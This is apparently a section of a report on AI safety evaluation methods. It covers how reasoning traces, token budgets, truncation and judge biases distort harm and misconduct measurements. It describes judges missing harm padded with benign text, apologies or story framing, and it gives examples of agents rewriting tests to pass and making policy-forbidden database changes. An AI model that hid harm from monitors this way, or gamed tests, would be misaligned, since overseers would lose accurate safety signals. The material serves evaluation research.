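When an output contains both a reasoning trace and an answer, the evaluator has to choose which to judge. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, gives an example in which Qwen3-8B is asked for help evading a drug test. The model sets out detailed strategies in its reasoning and then refuses in its answer. An evaluator would label this output "safe" based on the answer alone but "harmful" based on the trace.

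In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured how often the reasoning trace and the final answer differ in harmfulness. They gave about 41,000 prompts to each of 15 reasoning models and had two language models score every trace and every answer from 1 to 5 on each of 20 safety principles. A trace or answer counted as harmful if the two judges' average score reached 4 on any principle. They call an output a "leak" if only the reasoning is harmful and an "escape" if only the answer is.

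For all 15 models, the reasoning had a higher average severity than the answer. The largest gap was 0.0278 points, for Gemini Pro 3.1. The gap is small partly because it is averaged over 20 principles and mostly harmless responses. It is equivalent to about half a point on one principle per prompt. Li, Hou and colleagues checked the judges against three people on 80 samples, and the judges agreed with the people at least as well as the people agreed with one another. Part of the gap may still come from traces that describe a danger while deciding to refuse, which a judge could rate as more severe than a plain refusal.

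The harmful-response rate depends on which part of the output is scored. Suppose that, out of 1,000 outputs, 60 are harmful in both the reasoning and the answer, 50 only in the reasoning, and 20 only in the answer. The rate is then 11% for the reasoning, 8% for the answer, and 13% if harm in either part counts. An evaluator who wants the answer's rate but uses a window that ends inside the reasoning gets 11%. That is 3 points too high, and 70 individual verdicts are wrong (50 false positives and 20 false negatives).

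Here, a leak is a form of late recovery and an escape is a form of late harm. Even a window that covers most of the trace can miss the point where harmful behaviour starts. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark that labels harmful behaviour in traces, finds that some models override their safety constraints gradually while others turn abruptly to planning harm.

The score should cover whatever the model's developer exposes. If users see the trace, or the developer stores it or passes it to other software, a refusal at the end doesn't undo what the trace contains. If nobody outside the developer can read the trace, the answer better measures what users receive, though the trace can still help explain a failure.

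The choice between scoring the reasoning and scoring the answer also affects how well a safety method appears to work. Li, Hou and colleagues tested a method that adjusts a model's internal activations as it writes. On prompts from unfamiliar sources, the largest reduction in harmful outputs for any model was 62.7% when they scored the reasoning and 48.1% when they scored the answers.

If an output is cut off before the model reaches its answer, only the reasoning can be scored. In their DeepSeek-R1 study, Li and colleagues did not report how many outputs had reached an answer at each length limit. The judge may often have scored reasoning alone at the two shorter limits, and reasoning plus an answer at the longest. Some of the reported effect of length may therefore come from whether the output included an answer.

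### Judging a response with no content

A judge that receives no real response must still return a label, and that label may count in the model's favour. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on requests written in disguised characters, and the models often just copied the text back. To check how their refusal judge, GPT-5-mini, labelled such copies, the researchers sent it the disguised text alone. It labelled all 1,500 items as refusals.

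The fault affected only responses with no content of their own. When the researchers added the same disguised text to real responses, the refusal rate changed by at most 9 percentage points. On ordinary requests, the judge's refusal rate was 79 to 82 points higher for harmful prompts than for harmless ones on three of the four models. The judge was also following its prompt, which told it to treat a copied or irrelevant response as a refusal. The researchers' separate harm judge had a different fault: it reported a successful attack for 61 to 70% of responses to harmless plain-text requests, even though those requests contained no attack.

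How the refusal judge labeled copies affected real results. For one version of the Tülu 3 model and one type of disguise, only 34 of 100 responses to harmful requests were usable, and 23 of 100 to harmless ones, because of copying. Under the judge's own labels, the model's refusal rate was 12 percentage points higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones. The gap was 36 points when copies were excluded, 7 when they all counted as refusals, and 18 when none did.

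Zhang, Xu and colleagues didn't test outputs that ran out of tokens during reasoning, but the same instruction could easily lead a judge to treat a blank answer, or an unfinished trace that never addresses the request, as a refusal. They list twelve defects in their own measurements, six of which made models look safer. They suggest this is because a broken safety evaluation tends to show no successful attacks, and nobody checks a reassuring result for errors.

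An evaluator can easily check whether the judge labels missing answers as refusals by giving it some blank responses and some reasoning traces without answers. If it does, a simple rule can label such outputs "no answer" before they reach the judge.

### Budgets for agents

An agent works through a task in steps. In each step, it might run a command, read the result and decide what to do next. The evaluator ends the run after a set number of steps, tokens, hours or dollars. Token budgets are often in the millions because they usually include the text the agent reads, and the agent may reread much of its history at every step.

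The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how these budgets affect results on tests of hacking ability. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes AISI's tests with the security company Irregular, in which AISI gave agents a budget of 50 million tokens and Irregular gave them 1,000 steps. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

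AISI describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% of the time at 50 million. That gain, about 5 percentage points per doubling of tokens, could take the model past a threshold that matters for a release decision.

Evaluators can measure the effect of the budget much as they would sweep the length of a saved response. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave agents large budgets and recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first reached its best score. If run $i$ has a best score of $s_i$ and reaches it after $\kappa_i$ tokens, its score at a budget of $t$ tokens is

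$$S_i(t) = \begin{cases} s_i & \text{if } \kappa_i \le t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Averaging this over all runs gives a curve of success against budget, so one set of long runs supplies the result for every smaller budget. As with a single response, the method works only if the model has no information about its budget.

The table gives average gains for six models on tests of mathematics, expert knowledge, software and medicine. The smaller budget is typical of published results or, where practice varies, the top of the range.

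| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, are small partly because of the token budget at which the comparison starts. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on these benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. HealthBench is a better example of a test where performance levels off, since all six models stopped improving within its typical budget of 16,000 tokens. AISI also notes that results from METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, suggest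 that some software tasks may not keep benefiting from very large budgets.

To decide whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues measured its slope over the last doubling of the budget. If $y(B)$ is the success rate in percent at the full budget $B$, the slope is

$$g = \frac{y(B) - y(B/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

Growth counted as weak if $g$ was below 1, meaning the last doubling added less than 0.3 percentage points. On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still above this threshold at 50 million tokens.

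### Why a low budget gives a lower bound

An agent's success rate at a small token budget is a lower bound on its rate at a larger one, apart from random variation, provided the evaluator counts any success during the run. An agent that breaks into a system after 3 million tokens would also have succeeded with a budget of 50 million, and one that fails within 3 million might have succeeded with more. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only an agent's first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, agents often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

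The shortfall is largest on the hardest tasks. AISI compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any agent used to succeed, on 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks. This minimum rose in proportion to human time raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. One simulated network attack, "The Last Ones", would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

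The token budget affects AISI's main summary of hacking ability, the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes four times out of five. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate for the best recent models from roughly 2 hours to 14, and for another recent model from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it comes from extending a fitted curve past AISI's longest task, which takes 12 hours.

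ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token budget so that results remain comparable. Without this limit, AISI says, success rates become too high to calculate a time horizon. But the limit holds newer models back more, because they gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Results from the smaller budget alone would therefore understate both the latest models' capabilities and the rate of improvement.

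Large token budgets cost much more than the longer chat responses in the earlier examples. AISI's 50-million-token runs cost about \$10 each on average, and always less than \$60. At the average price, running 71 tasks five times each would cost about \$3,550 per model, compared with \$8.53 for 1,000 complete chat responses. But almost any attacker could afford \$10, so a test with a much smaller budget may miss attacks that are practical today.

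Several short runs are a poor substitute for one long run. McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget across parallel attempts and found that this helped least on tasks where the agent works in a persistent environment, such as a computer system. An agent that needs 30 million tokens to work through a network won't finish in any of five 10-million-token runs.

A run may also end because of a limit other than tokens. In *Seeking in Space*, 29.5% of Gemma 4's runs in one setting ended because the history no longer fit in the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can read at once. AISI works around this by having the model replace older history with a summary.

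Even a very large budget can leave a capability untested. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview did not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary computer network it had to get through first, so the result gives little information about how well it could attack the equipment itself.

### Misconduct after the budget runs out

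Other agent evaluations test whether a model misbehaves while doing an ordinary task. Suppose an evaluator asks an agent to repair a program that fails its tests, and runs the task 100 times. In six runs, the agent gives up on the program after 6 million to 9 million tokens and rewrites the tests so that they pass. An evaluator who stopped each run at 5 million tokens would see no misconduct.

The earlier rule of $3/N$ gives an upper limit of about 3% on the misconduct rate, but only for the first 5 million tokens. The true rate for complete runs in the example is 6%.

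A measured misconduct rate is also a lower bound, since later tokens can add misconduct but can't remove what has already happened, but this bound is much less useful. A success rate of 20% at a small budget shows that the agent can do at least a fifth of the tasks, while a misconduct rate of zero gives a lower bound of zero, which is true of any rate. Evaluators can also see that a failed hacking run is unfinished, but they can't distinguish a run that stopped before the agent misbehaved from one in which it never would have.

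It is also hard for an evaluator to predict how large a token budget would be enough. For tests of capability, the time a person needs to do the task gives a rough guide. Misconduct, however, may depend on a situation that arises only late in the run, such as the agent finding a password it shouldn't use or running out of honest approaches. The first 5 million tokens may contain no sign of what the agent will do then.

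Evaluators can record the token count at which misconduct first appears in each run and the share of runs that were cut off at the token limit. If most first incidents occur near the limit and many runs were cut off, a higher limit will probably reveal more misconduct. The judge must also see the later steps, because it can miss misconduct in those steps if it reads a shortened transcript.

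## Scoring complete outputs reliably

A verdict can cover only part of a long output even when the model generated all of it. The evaluation software may shorten the text before the judge receives it, or the judge may receive the full text and miss the one passage that matters. Neither fault shows up in the saved output, so evaluators have to test for both.

### Text the judge never receives

A judge model can handle a limited number of tokens, and its instructions and verdict use some of them. If the limit is 4,096 tokens, with 400 for instructions and 20 for the verdict, 3,676 remain for the output. When the text is too long, some software stops with an error, and some drops the excess without a warning. Dropping the end removes any harmful content there, while dropping the beginning may remove the judge's instructions or the user's request.

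Evaluators also shorten text on purpose, especially for agents, whose tools can return pages of data. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) studied 2,160 runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle requests from simulated customers of an airline and a shop. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, received only the first 600 characters of each tool result. If a transcript exceeded 12,000 characters (roughly 3,000 tokens), the code removed the middle.

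Im then tested whether the missing text had affected the verdicts. Two people had labelled 120 of the runs, and 57 of these had transcripts over the limit. Im gave the same judge the complete transcripts of all 120, with the same prompt and settings. Eight verdicts changed, five from fail to pass and three from pass to fail. The judge's agreement with the human labels on whether the agent had handled the task correctly rose from 58.4% to 60.4% (95% interval for the change: −1.7 to +6.3 points). Repeated calls on the same text gave different verdicts about 2% of the time, so a few of the eight changes may be random.

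In 11 of the labelled runs, the agent changed the database when the policy forbade it, for example by cancelling a reservation that the airline's rules did not allow the customer to cancel. The judge passed all 11 when it was given the shortened transcripts and 10 when it was given the complete ones. This is weak evidence that shortening transcripts is harmless, because a judge that can't detect a violation will pass the run whether or not the relevant text is there. Im ran a stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, only on the complete transcripts, and it passed 6 of the 11. Shortening the transcripts might have reduced its accuracy more.

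Repeating the judgment didn't reveal the problem either. GPT-4.1-mini gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of the runs, but it agreed with the benchmark's own check, which compares the final database with the correct one, on only 56.2%. Giving the judges the policy document didn't solve the problem. GPT-4.1-mini still passed all 11 violations. GPT-5.6 Sol caught all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 runs that the human labellers had judged correct in every respect, up from 11 without the policy.

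A simple rule that uses no model did better on the violations. It compares whether the task called for a database change with whether the agent made one. It flagged all 11 violations, but this is partly true by definition, since Im counted a run as a violation only if the agent had made a change the task did not call for. The rule missed 29 of the 53 runs in which people judged the agent's decision about a change to be wrong. In most of the runs it missed, the task did call for a change, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

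Missing text clearly mattered elsewhere in the same experiment. In some runs, a second model had to approve each change before the agent could make it. It received at most the last 20 messages, and only the first 800 characters of each. In one run, the status of the customer's order began at character 950 of a tool result. The second model rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly on the grounds that the conversation did not confirm the order's status, and the software then ended the run. Im found a similar fault in the transcripts prepared for the human labellers and corrected it before they started.

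### Harm overlooked in long text

Chao and colleagues compared six judges on 200 jailbreak prompts with responses and 100 harmless examples from another dataset. The three experts agreed about 95% of the time on the jailbreak examples. Of the 300 examples, 110 are harmful. The table shows how often each judge made each kind of error.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless responses flagged | Harmful responses missed |
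|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-matching rule | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

Agreement with the experts is a poor basis for choosing a judge. A judge that labeled every response safe would agree with them on 63.3% of this set, more than the phrase-matching rule does. Llama Guard and the HarmBench classifier differ by only about 6 percentage points in agreement, but Llama Guard misses harmful responses at nearly five times the rate.

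The responses in this set reportedly stop at 150 tokens, so the figures in the table give little indication of whether a judge can find one harmful paragraph in a 3,000-token output.

Some evidence suggests that harmless text can hide harm from a judge. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 examples from the same set, half of them harmful, and added harmless text to the responses. Some judges then missed much more of the harmful content, although it was still there. HarmBench's classifier missed a larger share as the added text grew longer. The researchers designed this as an attack on the judge, so it may exaggerate what happens in ordinary outputs. Still, a model that surrounds a harmful passage with a lot of ordinary advice produces similar text.

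A judge that overlooks late harm also makes truncation error look smaller than it is. In the earlier example, Model A had 40 outputs that were harmful only in full and 10 that looked harmful only when truncated, which gave a truncation error of −3 points. If the judge had found only 28 of the 40, the measured error would have been −1.8 points. If it had found only 10, the measured error would have been zero, and the evaluator might have concluded that a 150-token window was long enough.

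### Apologies, style and wordiness

Many judges did poorly, as described earlier, on the unusual outputs that Mazeika and colleagues gave them, which included refusals followed by compliance.

Mazeika and colleagues want judges to pass such tests because researchers develop attacks and defences to score well on the judge, and may end up exploiting its mistakes. Some earlier studies had scored an attack with the same measure the attack was designed to maximise. The tests do not cover outputs that begin by complying and later recover, or outputs cut off by a token limit.

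An apology can influence a judge even when the harmful text that follows is unchanged. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) gave 11 judge models two copies of the same response, one with an apology added at the start. In one example, an apology for being unable to respond is followed by ten tweets promoting a conspiracy theory. The two copies were equally safe, but most judges tended to choose the one with the apology. GPT-4 Turbo was the most affected, with a net preference of 98% for the apology. Command R tended to choose the copy without it, and Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

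The 98% figure probably overstates the effect on ordinary safety labels. When two texts are nearly identical, a slight preference can decide every comparison, yet the judge might still label both texts harmful if it scored them separately. In a more realistic test, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared responses from two different models and added the apology to one model's responses. This changed that model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points.

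Wordiness alone seems to matter less. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had a model lengthen responses without changing their meaning, win rates moved by less than 2.5 points. Length can matter more in other tasks. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) found that LLM judges of programming chats preferred longer explanations, while developers preferred shorter ones. Those explanations came from different models and could differ in content as well as length.

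The style of a response can also change how many harmful responses a judge misses. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite the responses in their set as bullet points, news or stories. People labelled the new versions and agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time. Bullet points had little effect on the judges, but HarmBench's classifier missed 36% of the harmful responses (18 of 50) when they were rewritten as stories, up from 12% (6 of 50). WildGuard's miss rate rose from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer harmful responses when they were rewritten as stories, but it also flagged more of the harmless ones.

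Errors like these can create a difference between two equally safe models. Suppose 30% of each model's outputs are harmful, and one model tends to write in a narrative style. With the error rates that Eiras and colleagues measured, HarmBench's classifier would report

$$0.30 \times 0.88 + 0.70 \times 0.22 \approx 41.8\%$$

for the model with the ordinary style and

$$0.30 \times 0.64 + 0.70 \times 0.14 = 29.0\%$$

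for the narrative one. The error rates come from only 50 harmful and 50 harmless examples, so the 13-point gap is rough. It is as large as many of the differences that safety evaluations report between models.

An evaluator can't rule out these biases by choosing the judge that agrees best with people. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges with higher agreement were not necessarily more resistant to misleading wording. If most of the safe responses in a labelled set contain an apology, a judge that favours apologies can do well on that set. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. Combining several judges helped, but even the best combinations remained sensitive to wording.

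### Cut-off text judged as finished

Some outputs in a "full-output" evaluation will still be incomplete because they reached the generation limit. Unless the evaluator tells the judge that an output was cut off, the judge may score it as if the model had ended it there.

DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, compared how five judges scored cut-off and complete responses. They fine-tuned versions of two small models, Granite and Qwen, to coach dental hygiene students, and limited each response to 1,536 tokens. None of the Granite responses reached the limit. In two of the Qwen versions, 35 responses reached the limit and 365 did not.

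All five judges gave the cut-off responses lower scores for following instructions, with drops ranging from 0.17 for a Granite judge to 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Four judges also gave them much lower scores for relevance, but the Granite judge's score hardly changed (0.98, against 0.99 for complete responses). GPT-6.1 Sol scored the cut-off responses slightly higher for completeness than the complete ones (0.81 against 0.78), which DeShong and colleagues regard as a failure of the judge.

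DeShong and colleagues also warn that the cut-offs were not random. Only Qwen models produced them, and nearly all the cut-off responses had already given their feedback before continuing with repeated, unrelated or invented text. The lower scores may therefore reflect this extra text rather than the missing ending. The completeness score is also less surprising, since a response can cover all the clinical points before the extra text begins. With only 35 cut-off responses, they gave no confidence intervals. They scored safety elsewhere in the study but not in this comparison, so the results are only indirect evidence about safety judges.

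The cut-off responses still affected which model looked better. For the versions trained on the most data, Granite led Qwen in 29 of 35 comparisons, which covered seven measures with each of five judges. Excluding Qwen's 11 cut-off responses reduced that to 26. For the versions trained on 2,000 examples, Granite met the researchers' standard for a clear advantage on relevance and following instructions, but it met the standard on neither when Qwen's 24 cut-off responses were excluded. Excluding cut-off responses is hard to justify if users would receive the same rambling text, so readers need both results.

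An evaluator can isolate the effect of a missing ending by clipping complete outputs and having the judge score each clipped text twice, once with a note that a limit stopped it and once without. The text is the same both times, so any consistent difference in the verdicts comes from the note. The judge's instructions also need to describe the text accurately. Im's prompt described the transcript as complete even when the code had removed the middle and left a marker in its place.

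### Testing a judge on long outputs

Reliable scoring starts with saving the exact text the judge received, after the software has added instructions and applied any length limit. A short program can then check that each saved output appears in full in the judge's input. Checking only the last few words would miss cuts to the middle of an output, like those in Im's study. The same check should cover the documents given to human labellers.

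The log should also keep the judge's raw replies. Gemma-4-31B-it, one of the judges DeShong and colleagues used, returned no usable score in 137 of 8,400 cases. These cases tended to involve longer prompts, and rerunning the judge gave the same failures. For models that write long outputs, the measured rate of harmful outputs will be too low if the evaluation code counts unreadable replies as "safe" and too high if it counts them as "harmful".

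Once the evaluator knows that the text arrives intact, planted passages can test whether the judge finds harm in it. The evaluator collects long harmless outputs from the model under test and inserts a passage that people have already labelled harmful near the beginning, in the middle or near the end. The judge scores each version, along with the original output and the passage by itself. For 100 outputs of about 3,000 tokens, the results might be:

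| Text given to the judge | Flagged as harmful (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Harmful passage alone | 97 |
| Long output, passage near the beginning | 94 |
| Long output, passage in the middle | 71 |
| Long output, passage near the end | 83 |
| Long output, no passage | 3 |

This judge flags the harmful passages when they are scored alone but misses 29% of them in the middle of a long output. The 95% interval for the 71% detection rate is about 62% to 80%, so 100 outputs are enough to show a serious problem but not to measure it precisely. If detection had fallen to about 3% beyond a certain position, the likely cause would be a length limit that the log check missed.

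Planted passages may be easier to find than natural ones because they interrupt the surrounding text. Matching their topic and style to the output makes the test more realistic. Some versions should open with an apology or a refusal, since that wording may affect the judge most when the harm comes late. The test should also include any outputs the evaluator already has in which people have found late harm.

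### Scoring overlapping chunks

Evaluators can divide a long output into chunks and have the judge score each one. The chunks can be close in length to the responses that researchers use to test judges, and a harmful passage makes up a larger share of a chunk than of the whole output. They should overlap so that a boundary does not split a passage in two. With chunks of 500 tokens that start every 250 tokens, any passage of up to 250 tokens falls entirely inside at least one chunk. For an output of $L$ tokens, with chunks of $C$ tokens that start every $S$ tokens, the number of chunks is

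$$m = 1 + \left\lceil \frac{L-C}{S} \right\rceil$$

when $L$ is at least $C$. An output of 3,500 tokens gives 13 chunks. At the prices used earlier, with 400 tokens of instructions for each chunk, Haiku 5.5 would score 1,000 such outputs in chunks for about \$1.30, compared with about 40 cents for scoring them whole.

A judge that sees only one chunk of an output may not be able to tell whether a sample scam email is there to help someone commit fraud or to teach them to recognise it. Harm can also be spread over several chunks, as in a plan whose individual steps seem harmless. The judge should therefore score the whole output as well as the chunks.

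The simplest way to combine chunk scores is to take the maximum, so that one harmful chunk makes the whole output harmful. This catches more harm, but every extra chunk gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless chunks, and its mistakes are independent, the share of harmless outputs it flags is

$$1-(1-f)^m$$

With $f$ at 1%, the share rises quickly with length:

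| Output length (tokens) | Chunks | Harmless outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 1,500 | 5 | 4.9% |
| 3,500 | 13 | 12.2% |

A model that writes long harmless answers would look more dangerous than one that writes short harmless ones. The judge's mistakes tend to cluster, because a topic that causes an error in one chunk will probably cause one in the next. The share of the longest harmless outputs wrongly flagged would then fall between 1% and 12.2%. An evaluator can measure this share directly by running the whole procedure on long outputs that people have labelled harmless.

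Suppose a model writes 1,000 outputs of 3,500 tokens each, and 50 are harmful. Scoring each output whole finds 35 of the 50 and wrongly flags 10 others, giving a rate of 4.5%. This is close to the true 5% only because the false alarms partly offset the missed harm. Taking the maximum score over chunks finds 48 of the 50 but wrongly flags 116 others, if the judge's mistakes are independent. That gives a rate of 16.4%, more than three times the true rate.

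A stricter threshold for each chunk would reduce the false alarms, but to flag only 1% of harmless outputs with 13 chunks each, the judge could wrongly flag only about 0.08% of harmless chunks. By the earlier rule of $3/N$, confirming a rate that low would take nearly 3,900 harmless chunks with no false alarms. The stricter threshold would probably also make the judge miss some of the harm that the chunks were meant to find.

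A more practical use of a flagged chunk is to prompt a person to read the output. If every output flagged whole is also flagged in chunks, the two methods disagree on 119 of the 1,000 outputs. A person reading those would find 13 harmful outputs that whole-output scoring missed and dismiss the other 106 as false alarms. The rate would then be 5.8%, which is still too high because both methods wrongly flagged the same 10 outputs. Reading the 45 outputs flagged by both methods would remove those 10 and bring the rate to 4.8%. The last two harmful outputs are among the 836 that neither method flagged, so the evaluator should also have people read a random sample of those.

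The readers need the full output, with the flagged passage highlighted, and should not know which method flagged it. They also need a precise written standard. In Im's study, the two labellers at first agreed in only 65% of runs on whether the agent had followed the policy. They then settled one source of confusion by deciding that an agent complied if it corrected its own mistake before the end of the run. When they labelled the runs again separately, their agreement rose to 74%.

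## Saving cost by early stopping and by full scoring of a sample

An evaluator can use full outputs as evidence without scoring every output in full. Early stopping ends an output as soon as the judge finds harm in it and lets every other output run to its end. Two-phase sampling scores a short window of every output, then scores a random sample in full and uses the difference between the sample's short-window and full scores to correct the overall harm rate.

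### Stopping at the first harmful passage

Early stopping suits a criterion under which any harmful passage makes the whole output harmful. Nothing the model writes later can then make the output safe, so a correct "harmful" verdict on the opening is final. A "safe" verdict on the opening is provisional, because harm may still follow. The procedure for each output is:

1. Generate a block of tokens, for example up to token 150.
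2. Give the judge everything the model has written so far.
3. If the judge finds harm, record "harmful" and stop.
4. If the output has ended and the judge finds no harm, record "safe".
5. Otherwise, generate the next block and return to step 2.

Suppose a model's outputs have the lengths in the earlier cost example, and 120 of every 1,000 are harmful answers of 1,200 tokens. A judge that makes no mistakes reads each output at 150, 300 and 600 tokens and at the end. It finds 80 of the harmful answers at 150 tokens, 24 more at 300, 12 more at 600 and the last 4 at the end. Early stopping avoids 112,800 of the 402,000 output tokens, or 28%. At the prices used earlier, that saves \$2.26 in generation and adds about 4 cents in judging.

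The saving shrinks if the evaluator has to send a new request for each block, because the model then rereads the prompt and its own earlier text. In this example, the rereading would cost about \$1.05. Batch processing would save about \$4.27 on the same 1,000 prompts.

The saving also shrinks as models get safer, since only harmful outputs stop early. If 1% of the outputs are harmful, early stopping can avoid at most about 2.6% of the tokens.

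Early stopping saves more money when people do the reading. A labeller who stops at the first clearly harmful passage skips the same 28% of the text, which saves about \$210 per 1,000 outputs with three labellers at \$12 an hour. A hacking test can also end as soon as the agent succeeds, if the evaluator counts any success during the run.

### When later text can change the verdict

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, describe a streaming detector, which scores a response for harm while the model is still writing it. They want its verdicts to be "prefix-monotone", meaning that once an opening is unsafe, later tokens should not turn the verdict back to safe. A product filter meets this condition automatically, because it halts the response and there is no later text. An evaluator has to check whether the scoring criterion meets it too.

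Early stopping is often unreliable for criteria that judge the whole answer, because later text can change the verdict. In the earlier cleaning example, the warning against mixing bleach and descaler comes at token 180. A judge that checks for the warning at token 150 would record "harmful" and stop the model 30 tokens before the warning appears. A checklist of critical actions, like the one in *IatroBench*, has the same problem, since a missing action may still come in the last sentence. A sample scam email may look harmful until the model explains how to recognise the fraud. If any plausible ending could make the opening acceptable, the evaluator needs the full output.

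Early stopping also makes the judge's false alarms permanent. In the earlier table for Model A, 10 of 1,000 outputs were harmful only when truncated and 40 were harmful only in full. If the judge scores each output at 150 tokens and again at the end, early stopping counts both groups as harmful. The measured rate is then 13%, which is 1 point above the true rate of 12%, while the 150-token score alone was 3 points below it.

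### False alarms from repeated checks

As with overlapping chunks, each extra check adds a chance of a false alarm. An evaluator who checks Model A's outputs at all four lengths in the earlier sweep will wrongly stop at least 25 of the 1,000, and as many as 46 if no output triggers a false alarm at more than one length. The measured rate will therefore be between 14.5% and 16.6%.

*From Judgment to Interference* tested this with four classifiers trained on complete responses. The researchers ran each classifier once on the complete response, then again after every token. In the token-by-token test, a response counted as harmful after a set number of flags, which the researchers chose between one and ten to give the best results on separate data. False alarms still rose for every classifier.

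| Classifier | Benign responses flagged, complete text | Benign responses flagged, checked at every token |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 3.1% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3.2% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.9% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.7% | 36.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter classifier caught more of the harmful responses when it checked every token (98.4%, up from 92.3%), but it also raised many false alarms. A detector of the same size that the researchers trained on partial text flagged only 2.3% of the benign responses and caught 97.2% of the harmful ones. The false alarms therefore come largely from using a classifier on text unlike its training data.

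*SentGuard* found the same pattern with checks after each sentence. On the paper's own test set, which includes reasoning traces, WildGuard had an F1 score of 95.4 out of 100 on complete responses (F1 falls with both missed harm and false alarms). But when it checked safe responses sentence by sentence, it flagged 45% of them at least once, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 59%. GPT-5.5 flagged only 7% on this test set but 25% and 29% on two others, so using a strong general model doesn't remove the risk of false alarms.

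One remedy is to wait for several flagged tokens. In *From Judgment to Interference*, requiring more flagged tokens raised precision, the share of flagged responses that were harmful, from about 84% to 98%. Recall, the share of harmful responses the detector caught, fell from about 99% to 91%. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) point out in *HaloGuard 2.0* that a rule requiring a long run of high scores can never flag a very short harmful answer. Their detector stops a response if one token scores at least 0.975 or two tokens in a row score at least 0.70.

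A confirmation step may be simpler for an evaluation. When the cheap judge flags an opening, a stronger judge or a person reads it, and the output continues if they disagree with the flag. The evaluator can also let doubtful outputs continue. The detectors in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) have a third label, "controversial", for text whose safety depends on context or policy. An evaluator who stopped only on "unsafe" would judge the controversial outputs on their full text.

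Long outputs need the most care. *TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a streaming detector unrelated to the reasoning benchmark of the same name, gives each token a risk $q_i$ and combines the risks as

$$R_t = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-q_i)$$

The total can only rise, so if every token of a harmless response had a risk of 0.001, it would pass the detector's threshold of 0.5 at token 693. Training can teach the detector to give safe text lower values, and it seems to have done so in most of the researchers' tests. On one set of Qwen responses, TRACE wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe ones when scoring them during processing and 5.0% when scoring them in full. The researchers' version of Kelp flagged 7.5% during processing and 2.6% in full. On a second dataset, however, both detectors produced most of their false alarms in the longest fifth of the safe responses.

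### How far into a response detectors find harm

Streaming detectors often flag harmful responses early. The detector in *From Judgment to Interference* caught about half of them within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. SentGuard needed an average of 4.7% of the response on the WildGuardTest benchmark, and stopping generation there would have saved 451 tokens per unsafe response. On BeaverTails, where responses are shorter, it needed 26.7% and would have saved 64 tokens.

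These figures depend on the detectors as much as on the text. The table shows what share of the unsafe WildGuardTest responses each of three detectors in the SentGuard study had flagged after a given number of sentences.

| Detector | 1 sentence | 2 sentences | 4 sentences | 6 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 83.5% | 88.7% | 92.6% | 94.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 36.6% | 41.9% | 53.5% | 59.9% |
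| GPT-5.5 | 23.4% | 39.4% | 61.3% | 72.6% |

All three use the same benchmark. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, a two-sentence window would miss about 60% of the unsafe responses, though it would look nearly sufficient judging by SentGuard's results.

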